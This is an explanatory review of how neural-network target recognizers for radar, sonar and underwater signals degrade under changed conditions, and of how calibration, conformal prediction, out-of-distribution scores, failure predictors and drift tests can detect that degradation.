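Measured images of foreign military vehicles are scarce, so engineers often train on simulated ones. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *IRASNet*, used a public set of 1,345 pairs, in which each simulated image reproduces the vehicle, viewing angle and direction of one measured MSTAR image. They trained networks on the simulated half, together with altered copies of it. For a more difficult test, they cut the vehicles and shadows out of the measured images and pasted them onto other countryside and urban backgrounds. They also tried removing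 the background before training, with software that separates target and shadow from the rest. The results for a standard network, ResNet, were:

| What ResNet received | Simulated images | Measured images | Measured vehicles on new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.9% | 93.8% | 87.7% |
| Target and shadow only | 99.8% | 70.1% | 58.8% |

The whole-image losses of 6 and 12 points are small compared with Shaya's, but the change in conditions was also smaller, because the simulation used the same viewing angles as the test images and the measured vehicles were all imaged on flat grassland in MSTAR.

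Hiding the background helped in Shaya's scene change but made things worse here. Shaya placed the square using bounding boxes that came with the dataset. Jang and colleagues used software that had to locate the vehicle on its own, and in low-contrast measured images it could remove the vehicle along with the ground. A step that engineers add to protect a network from a shift can therefore fail because of that shift.

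Jang and colleagues also varied the strength of the clutter. When they lowered the target-to-clutter ratio by 3 decibels, which doubles the clutter's power relative to the target, their network's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 70.4%. The accuracy of an earlier method, designed to withstand changes in clutter, fell from 86.2% to 45.1%. Raising the ratio by 3 decibels barely changed the accuracy of either.

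### Ships that the network has heard before

Passive sonar has a problem similar to the grass in MSTAR images. Each ship's engine and propeller make a distinctive sound, so a network can learn to recognise individual ships instead of what tugs or tankers have in common. If recordings of the same ship appear in both the training and the test data, recognising that ship raises the network's test score.

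Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026), in *UniqueShip*, measured the effect on three datasets from hydrophones in the Strait of Georgia, near Vancouver. The labels come from AIS, the radio system with which ships broadcast their identity and position. For each dataset the researchers divided the recordings in two ways. They first did it at random, as is customary, so that many ships ended up on both sides. Then they assigned each ship to one side only and kept background recordings from the same day together. The same type of network, with the same preparation of the sound, gave these results:

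| Dataset | Classes | Ships shared between training and test | New ships only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTUAD | 5 | 88.8% | 41.6% |
| UniqueShip | 5 | 82.6% | 66.5% |
| DeepShip | 4 | 71.0% | 58.8% |

The training and test recordings came from the same hydrophones in the same strait, so this loss is due to new ships alone. The VTUAD figure is the least certain because that version of the dataset contains only 93 ships, five of them tankers, and accuracy varied by about 7 points depending on how the data was divided.

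On subsets of UniqueShip, doubling the number of ships raised accuracy by about 2.5 points, while doubling the recording time raised it by about one. At 2.5 points per doubling, closing the 16-point gap in the table would take more than six doublings, or about 80 times as many ships, and nobody knows whether the trend would continue that far.

Systems in use also normally encounter new ships. *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2025) splits the DeepShip dataset by date, using recordings up to November 2017 for training and later ones for testing. Almost 60% of the test samples come from ships absent from the training data. Some researchers have begun to keep ships from appearing in both training and validation data. *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (2026) assigns each ship to one or the other before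 cutting the recordings into short clips.

### Other distances and another coast

VTUAD comes in three versions, with ships up to 2, 3 or 4 kilometres from the hydrophone. The network in the original benchmark scored 93% to 95% when trained and tested on one version at a time, but 84% on all three together. *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* reports 96.6% on the combined recordings for a network that learns its own frequency filters. In the version with the nearest ships, about 60 of that network's 96 filters responded differently to tugs and to background noise. When ships up to 4 kilometres away were included, only the ten or so lowest-frequency filters still did, because the higher frequencies fade with distance.

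Neither result tests a new distance, since both networks were trained on all three versions. They may not test new ships either. Hashemi and colleagues found that VTUAD's published split appears to assign one-second clips to the training and test sets at random. On the 4-kilometre version, they measured 89% accuracy with that split and 42% on new ships. If the 96.6% result used the same split, part of that accuracy may come from recognising individual ships.

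One version of that network also takes in measurements of the water, such as temperature and salinity, which makes this more likely. Adding them raised accuracy from 91.6% to 96.3%. Its developers attribute the gain to the network adapting to changing water conditions. But all the clips from one ship's passage share nearly the same readings, so the readings could also help the network identify which passage a clip belongs to.

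In *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested four networks on ship recordings from a different coast than the one in their training data. They trained the networks on DeepShip, in which a hydrophone about 100 metres down recorded ships up to 2 kilometres away. They tested them on ShipsEar, which was recorded on the Atlantic coast of Spain in water at most 20 metres deep, with most ships passing within 50 metres. Three of the networks were ResNets without prior training on sound. The fourth was a foundation model trained on 300,000 hours of human speech and then adapted to ship recordings.

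| Network | DeepShip | ShipsEar, 5-second clips | ShipsEar, whole recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 95.9% | 62.3% | 60.0% |
| ResNet34 | 95.7% | 59.4% | 53.3% |
| ResNet50 | 92.5% | 68.2% | 70.0% |
| Speech model | 99.3% | 80.3% | 96.7% |

The speech model clearly transferred better to the new conditions than the ResNets did, but its 96.7% score on whole recordings is weak evidence that accuracy held. The test used only 30 recordings, all of passenger ships, and the model identified 29 correctly. A network that answered "passenger ship" to every sound would have scored 100%. Because the test included no cargo ships, it could not show whether the speech model had started to misclassify them as passenger ships.

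The figures in the DeepShip column are doubtful too. Judging by the number of clips in each part, Huang and colleagues seem to have split the data clip by clip, so the training and test data would share clips from the same ships and even the same passages. Using a different network, Hashemi and colleagues got 71% on DeepShip when they split whole recordings at random and 59% when no ship was in both the training and test data. If 59% is taken as the starting figure, the ResNets lost nothing on 5-second clips when tested on recordings from Spain. The comparison is rough because the networks and the test classes differ, but it shows how much a reported loss can depend on the starting figure.

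Other researchers have tried to make a network insensitive to conditions. ShipsEar contains several recordings of one passenger ship, the *Minho Uno*, at different distances, water depths and wind speeds, and even a gentle breeze visibly changes the signal. In *Adversarial multi-task underwater acoustic target recognition*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2024) added a second part to their network that estimates one of these conditions, such as the wind speed, from the features that the first part extracts. Training then adjusts the features so that the network can still recognize the ship but can't estimate the condition. Accuracy over 12 classes rose from 77.4% to 81.0%, which is three more of the 84 test clips. The test data covered the same range of conditions as the training data, and Xie and colleagues say that performance far from the coast and at long range remains uncertain.

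### From a simulated ocean to a real one

Underwater modems send data as sound, and a listener may want to know which type of signal an unknown modem is transmitting. Qian, An and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous 2D/1D Signal Representation Fusion for Underwater Acoustic Modulation Recognition*, trained networks to tell seven types apart, using only signals passed through a simulation of shallow water in the South China Sea. They then tested the networks on signals simulated for a location absent from the training data, and on signals recorded at sea in March and November 2025.

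The table shows the paper's network, SCP-TriCA, and the three strongest of the five others. The signals in both simulated columns are at least as strong as the noise.

| Network | Simulated, familiar waters | Simulated, new waters | At sea, March | At sea, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCP-TriCA | 95.3% | 93.7% | 91.1% | 94.9% |
| IQFormer | 94.0% | 91.1% | 71.0% | 63.8% |
| S&SEFM | 85.7% | 84.7% | 75.4% | 65.5% |
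| TSTR | 79.2% | 78.5% | 60.7% | 71.9% |

None of these networks lost more than 3 points of accuracy in new simulated waters. In the real sea, IQFormer lost 23 points in March and 30 in November. The ranking also changed, since IQFormer beat TSTR by about 13 points in the simulated test but was 8 points behind it at sea in November. From the simulated tests alone, a developer would have expected IQFormer to do nearly as well at sea as SCP-TriCA.

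SCP-TriCA is the best evidence here that accuracy can hold up in new conditions. It combines three descriptions of each signal: its energy over time and frequency, its repeating patterns, and statistics of its power. A learned gate sets how much weight the power statistics get for each signal, on the reasoning that noise and echoes seldom spoil all three descriptions equally. Accuracy fell when Qian and colleagues removed parts of the design.

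These results call for caution because the same team designed the network and the test, and two of the three simulated locations lie close to the sites of the sea trials. The network also needs the signal's frequency and bandwidth, which a listener in a real encounter would have to estimate first. Accuracy in simulation dropped to 65.5% when the noise was stronger than the signal.

*Angle-distance decomposition based on deep learning for active sonar detection* (Zhang, Zhang and Yang, 2025) tests a neural network for active sonar, which sends out a pulse and listens for the echo. The researchers simulated three oceans with different seabeds and depths of 1,000, 100 and 2,000 metres. The network's AUC, the probability that it scores a stretch of sound with an echo higher than one without, was 97.2%, 96.3% and 97.3%. But the paper doesn't state whether the researchers used one network for all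 three oceans or trained a new one for each. If they retrained it, the results show that the method can learn any of the three oceans, but they don't show what happens when the ocean changes after training. AUC also ignores the detection threshold, so it would not reveal a drift in the scores.

### What the test sets leave out

In all of these experiments, researchers chose what to change from what they could control or had on record, such as a viewing angle, a background, a ship or a stretch of coast. Zhou and colleagues list far more changes that a SAR system should withstand, including vehicles with moved parts, partial cover, jamming and different sensors. Several of these can occur at once in the field, and losses from single changes don't simply add up. In the sea trials of Qian and colleagues, new water was the change that mattered most, and even a careful simulation of it predicted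 the loss poorly.

Test sets also contain an unrealistic mix of observations. In a recognition test, normally every image contains a target, or background noise is one of several classes, and the classes are roughly equal in size. In surveillance, nearly all observations are empty, so 90% accuracy on a balanced test isn't enough to predict how many false alarms a system would raise in a day, or how that number would change in a storm.

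These losses could be measured only because the correct labels were known. Shaya's network assigned a type to every vehicle in the new scenes, just as it had in the old ones, so its output alone did not reveal the fall to 22.8%. The people who made the images knew which vehicles were in them, Qian and colleagues knew which signals they had transmitted, and the ships off Vancouver identified themselves by radio. A ship that switches off its transmitter to avoid attention has no label, so it appears in none of the ship classes, in training or in testing. UniqueShip counts a recording as background when AIS shows no ship within 8 kilometres, so if such a vessel did pass the hydrophone, its sound may be among those recordings.

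## Does a detector's confidence fall when it starts to fail?

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a December 2021 article on the news site Defense One, describes a US Air Force test of a target-recognition program. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanted view. It then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, said that with the second sensor the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but 90% confident.

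Simpson's remarks are the only source for this account. The article doesn't name the program, give the number of images or explain how the 90% was calculated. It could be an average confidence or the share of answers above some confidence level. The sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the angle, so the article doesn't show which change caused the failure. A 2026 retelling by Air Force Times says the 25% occurred "in real conditions", but the original article doesn't say that. The 25% accuracy is still believable, because Shaya's networks averaged 26% on vehicles seen 45 degrees away from the nearest training angle.

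### Confidence and calibration

A detector's confidence is the highest of its class scores, the ones that add up to one. A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the N test answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin b with the share of correct answers:

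calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in the bin. If every answer in the Air Force test had a confidence of 90%, the calibration error was 65 percentage points. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) points out a known weakness of the measure, which is that it depends on how one chooses the bins, especially when the test set is small.

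Rare targets create a worse problem, because a detector can be perfectly calibrated and never find one. Suppose 10 in a million observations contain a target, and a detector gives every observation a target probability of 0.001%, which is the true rate. The detector is then just as confident in its misses as in its correct "no target" answers.

### Why confidence can rise on strange data

With two classes, the network computes a raw score z, which is positive when the evidence favours a target, and converts it into a probability with the logistic function:

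p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A raw score z of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and a score of 10 gives 0.99995. Suppose that z is proportional to the strength of the echo and that the strongest echo in training scored 2. An echo five times as strong, perhaps from an unusual wave or a receiver with the wrong gain, then scores 10 and gets a probability close to 1. That high probability comes only from extending a line beyond the training data. Real networks are more complicated, but many are made of linear pieces, so their scores can also keep growing far from the training data.

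When a detector has two or more classes, the softmax function converts its raw scores to probabilities using only the differences between the scores. With two classes, scores of 12 and 2 give the first class a probability of 0.99995, and so do scores of −20 and −30. The low scores may mean that neither class fits, but the conversion discards that information.

Confidence can also fall on strange data, but it is hard to know beforehand whether it will. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, trained a network on five of the ten MSTAR vehicle types and tested it on all ten. Confidence separated the known types from the unknown ones fairly well. When they trained on the other five instead, the separation was much less distinct. An engineer who tried only the first split would have concluded that low confidence was a good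 warning of an unknown vehicle.

### Rescaling the scores

The simplest remedy is temperature scaling. After training, the developers divide all raw scores by one number, the temperature T, and choose T so that the probabilities best fit a labelled validation set. With T = 2, a raw score of 2 gives a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.88. Scaling doesn't change the order of the classes, so it doesn't affect accuracy.

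This assumes that the network is as overconfident on new data as it was on the validation data. If that assumption fails, the adjusted confidence can still be too high. For example, the extreme echo's raw score falls from 10 to 5, which still gives a confidence of 99.3%.

Ovadia and colleagues drew attention to calibration under distribution shift in 2019, but for years most researchers kept testing new calibration methods on data similar to the training data. In a much broader test, Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 networks on eight tasks with photographs and medical images, then measured calibration after real changes, such as a different scanner, population or tissue-staining method.

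For single networks, the researchers added photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the validation set until they made up about a tenth of it. Temperature scaling with these extra images worked at least as well after a shift as a method designed for shifted data. But on several tasks the networks were then less well calibrated on familiar data, probably because the texture photographs push the temperature up, which lowers confidence on everything. That would correct some of the overconfidence without making the network any better at telling familiar data from strange data.

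### Disagreement between networks

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task, usually from different random starting points. Developers average the networks' probabilities and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. If five networks give a target probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.20, the average is 0.67, although any of the first three used alone would have reported the target with at least 90% confidence.

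Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of three networks were better calibrated than single networks on both familiar and shifted data. For shifted data, applying temperature scaling to each network before averaging worked best. The texture photographs were very useful for a single network but often made ensembles worse. Ensembles of foundation models adapted to each task gave the best results overall.

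An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes, but networks trained on the same data can all learn the same shortcut. Shaya trained three networks with different random seeds for the scene change described earlier. Their accuracy on the new scenes averaged 22.8%, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. If the ground in an image misleads all three into choosing the same wrong vehicle, averaging their outputs gives a confident wrong answer.

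Dropout sampling imitates an ensemble with a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each step, so that it doesn't depend on any particular one. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. In dropout sampling they leave it on, run each observation through the network several times and measure how much the outputs vary. This avoids training several networks, but it assumes that switching off random units in one network produces the same spread of outputs as separately trained networks would.

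Variation between dropout runs did very badly at detecting unknown types of ship in radar images. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on two of three ship types (cargo, tanker and fishing) and tested whether they could detect the third. They measured this with the AUC, here the chance that a ship of the unknown type gets a higher uncertainty score than one of a known type. Guessing gives 50%. Across two datasets and all three unknown types, the variation over ten dropout runs gave an AUC of 49% to 52%, even with the best of six networks in each case. This is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because the researchers used dropout only in a small classifier on top of a large network that they left unchanged. If the large network gives a tanker nearly the same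 features as a cargo ship, dropout in the last few layers can't reveal the difference.

Results on camera images are more favourable. *ST-LoRA* (2026), a study of agricultural images, found that methods based on sampling several answers generally stayed better calibrated under shift than methods that rescale scores after training. It also reports that dropout was the weakest of the three sampling methods. A method called DDU was among the best calibrated on familiar images but deteriorated most under shift, so good calibration before a shift is a poor guide to calibration after it.

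*Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) measured uncertainty in camera detectors as entropy, which rises as a detector spreads its probabilities more evenly. Faster R-CNN became less confident as it started to fail. When it was given pictures of tattoos instead of ordinary photographs, its entropy nearly doubled, from 0.80 to 1.57, and a standard measure of its accuracy fell by about 76%. Entropy also rose in a group of faster detectors, but they still appeared overconfident. An operator watching for low confidence would need a different alarm level for each kind of detector, and could set it only by knowing how that detector behaves when it fails.

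In medicine, researchers usually measure uncertainty to decide which cases a person should review. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) describes a program that refers uncertain ultrasound images to a radiologist. In surveillance, such a rule can catch doubtful alerts, but it misses a target that the detector confidently scores as clutter.

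### A guarantee that depends on similar data

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers, such as "tanker or cargo ship", and guarantees how often the set contains the truth. It works with any network, calibrated or not. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) sets out the standard procedure, which for a guarantee of 90% could go as follows:

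1. Set aside 99 labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. For each one, calculate how badly the network did, for instance as one minus the probability it gave to the true answer.
3. Sort these 99 errors and take the 90th smallest as the limit.
4. For a new observation, include every answer whose error would be within the limit.

If the limit is 0.7, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.3.

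The guarantee comes from ranking the new observation's error among the other 99. If the new observation is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that all the observations were equally likely to arrive in any order, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the truth.

When targets are rare, a set that always contains only "no target" is right for nearly all observations, so it satisfies a 90% guarantee while missing every target. Developers can avoid this by using only target examples in steps 1 to 3. The set then includes "target" for at least 90% of real targets, provided that new targets are exchangeable with those examples.

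A change in conditions breaks the assumption. Suppose nine tenths of the calibration examples come from calm seas, where the sets contain the truth 95% of the time, and one tenth from rough seas, where they contain it only 45% of the time. Average coverage is then 90%. In a week of storms, coverage drops to 45%, and the procedure gives no sign of this. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes how coverage is too low when hard conditions become more common and too high when easy ones do.

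Reweighting the calibration examples can restore the guarantee in some cases. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes a 2019 proof by Tibshirani and colleagues for cases where only the distribution of inputs has changed. The guarantee holds again if each calibration example is weighted by how much more common its kind of input has become. In the storm example, the calm-sea examples would get a weight of zero, and the limit would come from the rough-sea examples alone. But this method requires knowing the weights and having calibration examples from rough seas.

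When no new labels are available, a network can be recalibrated using its own predictions as labels. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) tested this on standard small-image datasets in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*. Recalibration recovered part of the lost coverage but made the prediction sets larger. Their lower bound on coverage depends on the network's original accuracy and the size of the shift, so it guarantees little after a large shift.

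Simulated calibration data can also make up for the shortage of labels, but the simulation has to be very good. *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026), which studies sound in air rather than under water, used a simulation that closely matched the acoustics of the real recordings. The simulated and real data still differed enough to violate exchangeability. Rescaling each dataset by its own statistics brought them much closer, but not close enough for the guarantee to strictly apply.

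### Measuring how strange an observation is

All these methods use the detector's outputs. An out-of-distribution score instead measures how much an observation differs from the training data, and it can be high even when the detector's confidence is high. Most such scores use either reconstruction error or distance in feature space.

A reconstruction score needs an autoencoder, a network that compresses an observation into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the original from it. Developers train it only on familiar data. The list is too short to hold every detail, so the autoencoder comes to rely on regularities in those data. When an observation lacks them, the rebuilt version should be poor:

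reconstruction error = average of (rebuilt pixel − original pixel)²

Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach applied this to a small indoor radar whose images show distance and speed. In their first study, *Reconstruction-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Short-Range FMCW Radar* (2023), only a walking person counted as familiar. The unfamiliar objects included a fan, a toy car, swinging laundry and a robot vacuum cleaner. Their program divided each image into four patches and compressed the 1,024 values of each patch to 128 numbers. They trained it in six rooms and tested it in four others, because a network can easily learn the room instead of the person. It reached an AUC of 90.7% using a score calculated directly from the compressed numbers, without rebuilding the image.

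In their second study, *MCROOD*, Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach (2023) made the task harder by also counting people who sat or stood still as familiar. They trained one network to compress each observation and three to rebuild it, one each for sitting, standing and walking. The program calls an observation unfamiliar only if all three rebuild it badly. They compared this method with the confidence of three ordinary classifiers and with a distance score.

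The distance score uses features, the numbers that a classifier computes in its inner layers before it assigns a class. Training examples of the same class form a cluster in the space of these features, and the score measures how far a new observation lies from the nearest cluster. The version used here, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for the cluster's spread. With a single feature, it is the number of standard deviations between the observation and the class average.

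| AUC against unfamiliar objects | Sitting | Standing | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | 45–51% | 40–45% | 90–95% |
| Distance in feature space | 94–97% | 87–90% | 67–83% |
| Reconstruction error | 97% | 92% | 97% |

Confidence had an AUC below 50%, which means that the classifiers were usually more confident about fans and curtains than about people standing still. The reconstruction score did far better. But if its error rates are read in the usual way, a threshold that accepts 95% of the images of people standing still also accepts about half of the images of other objects.

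The good results also depended on a step outside the network. Kahya and colleagues added up 50 consecutive images, which cover about 2.5 seconds, because a person at rest barely moves except to breathe. In a test on single images, the reconstruction score's AUC fell to 13% for sitting and 21% for standing, which means the score usually rated people at rest as more unusual than the laundry.

### Strange and wrong are different things

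Awais and colleagues also tried distance scores on their ship images. The best AUC was 88%, for tankers in one dataset, but tankers in the other dataset reached only 49%, no better than chance. The same scores were often close to chance at separating right answers from wrong ones among the known ship types, which is a bigger problem for detecting degradation. After moving from one satellite's images to another's, one network labelled almost everything as cargo, recognising 99.8% of the cargo ships but no tankers or fishing boats.

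Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) directly tested the connection between how unusual an image is and whether a network misclassifies it, in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. They trained networks on simulated radar images of ten vehicle types. Adding strong random noise to the images during training raised average accuracy on measured radar images from 11–26% to 73–92%. They called a test image an outlier if its distance in feature space to the nearest training image exceeded the distance that 99% of the training data stay within. They examined four networks in detail.

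| Test images | Outliers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1–2% | High |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | Still high |
| Measured, from similar angles | 16–32% | Lower |
| Measured, from about 30 degrees | 82–96% | Lower |
| Photographs of household objects | 100% | No correct answer exists |

The clean simulated images scored as much further out of distribution than the measured ones, yet the networks classified them more accurately. On the images from 30 degrees, the network with the most outliers was also the most accurate of the four. Rainey and colleagues conclude that an out-of-distribution score cannot replace a measurement of accuracy.

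Their case is somewhat artificial. Training on heavily distorted images makes clean ones look unusual by design, and only 114 images, of two vehicle types, were taken from 30 degrees. But developers often distort training images on purpose to make a network robust, and the better this works, the more unusual but harmless images a monitor will flag. The score did reliably pick out data with no vehicle in them, which is useful if a sensor breaks.

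The number of alarms is also a practical obstacle. A monitor that flags 1% of familiar observations as outliers would raise 10,000 alarms a day in a system that processes a million of them daily. Operators could not follow up each one, but a sudden rise in the daily count would be informative, and tests on whole batches of data make use of this. Averaging confidence over a batch can also give an estimate of accuracy, but in radar tests by Zang and colleagues, five existing estimation methods had errors of 31% to 38% with five target classes.

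### Predicting the failure itself

One way to find a detector's errors is to train a second network to predict them. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) did this for a camera-based person detector in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*. They ran the detector on about 64,000 photographs in which every person was labelled, and marked a photograph "unsafe" if the detector had missed anyone. They then trained the predictor on most of these photographs.

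The predictor compares two descriptions of the same photograph, one from the inner layers of the detector and the other from DINO, a general-purpose image network. Training aligns the two descriptions when the detector finds everyone and separates them when it misses someone. The system rejects a photograph if the angle between its descriptions is too large. Zimmermann and colleagues set the limit on this angle so that the predictor would reject 5% of the safe photographs in a validation set, and used the same limit in all later tests. The table gives the share of people that the detector found in the photographs each monitor accepted.

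| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Rain, snow and fog | Average of six changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% |
| Distance in feature space | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| Failure predictor | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

The distance score was nearly useless on ordinary photographs, because a detector mostly misses people in them for reasons that don't make the image unusual. The failure predictor removed more than half of the misses from the accepted photographs. This is a strong answer to the objection that an unusual image is not the same as a detector error, as long as conditions stay the same.

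After a shift, most of the advantage disappeared. The new conditions included cartoons, sketches and tattoos as well as bad weather, and on average the detector still missed about two thirds of the people in photographs that the predictor had accepted. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* claims in its conclusion that the detector found 85% of people in accepted photographs under both familiar and new conditions, but its results table gives 34.2% for the new ones. The predictor still ranked unsafe photographs above safe ones fairly well under the new conditions, with an AUC of 80%, against 69% for the distance score. Part of the problem may therefore be the fixed limit, which the researchers could not readjust without labels from the new conditions.

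A failure predictor is itself a learned detector, trained to detect misses, and it can degrade for the same reasons. It also needs examples of misses for training. Zimmermann and colleagues had tens of thousands of photographs in which annotators had already marked every person. For a coastal radar, someone would first have to collect confirmed misses in a wide enough range of weather to include conditions like those of the next storm.

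## Can a change in the incoming data be detected, and does it mean harm?

A shift test examines many observations together, so it can reveal a change too slight to show in any one of them. It does this without labels, by comparing a window of new data with a reference set from conditions in which the detector worked well. It raises an alarm when a chosen measure of the difference between the two passes a set level.

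Two samples from the same conditions always differ a little by chance. Developers therefore work out how large the difference tends to be when nothing has changed, and set the alarm level so that the difference exceeds it by chance in, say, 5% of windows. Software usually reports the result as a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed. With a 5% false alarm rate, a p-value below 0.05 raises an alarm.

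### Three measures of difference

The simplest measure uses the scores the detector already produces. Suppose 95% of the scores in the reference set lie below 0.5, but only 85% of the new ones do, a gap of 10 percentage points. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest such gap at any cut-off. With n new observations and a much larger reference set, chance produces a gap above 1.36/√n only 5% of the time. For 200 new observations this limit is 9.6 points, so a gap of 10 raises an alarm.

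A network with five classes has five scores, and testing each one separately raises the probability of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the alarm level by the number of tests, so with an overall level of 0.05, at least one p-value must fall below 0.01 to raise an alarm.

Comparing outputs is easy, but it misses any change in the data that doesn't affect the scores. If a new type of boat gets the same low scores as the waves around it, the distribution of scores stays the same and the test doesn't detect the change.

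The kernel distance, or maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the observations themselves or a compressed description of them. A kernel is a formula for how similar two observations are, for example

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ)

This equals 1 for identical observations and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate that σ controls. The squared distance between the two samples is

MMD² = (average k within the old data) + (average k within the new data) − 2 × (average k between old and new)

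where the averages leave out each observation's similarity to itself. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each sample and also 0.6 between them, the result is zero. If it is only 0.45 between them, the result is 0.3. To judge whether 0.3 is a lot, the developers pool the two samples, shuffle them, split them again and recalculate. After 1,000 shuffles, the p-value is the share that gave a distance at least as large as the original one.

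With enough data, this kernel can detect any difference between two distributions. DataEval's example is a sensor whose channels had independent noise that has become correlated, a change that testing each channel separately can miss. But the computing time grows with the square of the sample size.

A domain classifier is a second program, trained to tell old data from new. Developers train it on half of the old data and half of the new, then count its correct answers on the rest. If nothing has changed, it should be right half the time. With 100 test observations, half old and half new, 61 correct answers are enough to raise an alarm at the 5% level. With 10,000, an accuracy of 51% is enough. The classifier also ranks the new observations by how new they look, which gives engineers examples to inspect.

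### How many observations a test needs

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is an influential early comparison of these methods. It used two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs. The researchers altered the test images in ways such as adding noise, rotating them or removing images of one class, and varied how strong each change was and how many images it affected. The table shows the share of changes that three of the methods detected, with each test run at the 5% significance level.

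| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on a classifier's outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Kernel distance between compressed images | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing the classifier's outputs worked best overall, although the theory behind this approach covers only label shift. Anyone with a working classifier already has what the test needs.

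Detection rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the change. With 20 images, the output tests detected 54% of the large changes, but they needed 10,000 images to detect the same share of the small ones. When Rabanser and colleagues removed some or all images of a single class, the tests detected the removal in 7% of cases with 100 images and in 40% with 1,000.

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the detection rates of *Failing Loudly* to within 3 to 5 percentage points on average. It then tried several tests on 137.5 million rows of data from an online retailer, with artificial changes inserted. A fast approximation of the kernel distance detected 80% of the strong changes with 3% false alarms. Separate tests on each column raised an alarm on every window, including the unchanged ones. The paper attributes this to columns that resemble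 identification numbers, whose values differed between samples whether or not changes had been inserted. A time stamp or frame counter left in a radar's data could have the same effect.

Much smaller windows can be enough when many properties of the data change at once. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained networks on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on another. One network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. On that network's features, a test that adds up the squared gaps at all cut-offs, instead of taking the largest gap, consistently detected the change from 16 images. Scores for single images separated the two collections only moderately, with an AUC of 71% to 77%. But the collections differed in region, camera and much else, so the result is weak evidence about detecting a slow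 change in one sensor. The detection rate also ignores false alarms on unchanged data, so a test that always raised an alarm would score 100%.

### The trouble with testing every day

A test at the 5% level that runs once a day will raise about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05) if the incoming data never change. The chance of at least one in the first two weeks is 51%. Running the test every hour would produce more than one false alarm a day.

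Operators can limit false alarms by making each test stricter. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at 5%, the Bonferroni correction requires a daily significance level of 0.05/365, or about 0.00014. With 200 observations a day, this raises the gap needed to trigger an alarm from 9.6 to 15.5 percentage points, so the test misses more real changes. Continuing to test at this level after the year ends pushes the total chance of a false alarm above 5%.

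Fixed alarm levels that ignore window size can cause far more false alarms. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with no drift. One test compared histograms using the population stability index, with the customary alarm level of 0.2. It raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 observations a day, but on fewer than two days with 200. With ten bins, chance alone gives an average index of about 9/n for n observations, or 0.18 when n is 50. Singh's other conclusions need more caution. For example, Singh claims that the Bonferroni correction reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables show identical counts with and without it.

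### Betting against "no change"

A test martingale allows continuous monitoring with one limit on false alarms for the whole period. Its value behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets on each observation that conditions have changed. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so the gambler's expected money after each bet equals the money before it. If conditions have changed, the bets favour the gambler and the money tends to grow.

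If the data have not changed, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A gambler who stops on reaching 20, and gets there with probability p, has at least 20p on average, because the money can never be negative. A fair game keeps the average at 1, so p is at most 1/20. This holds for any number of bets, so operators can check the total after every observation without raising this limit. In general, the chance of ever reaching C is at most 1/C.

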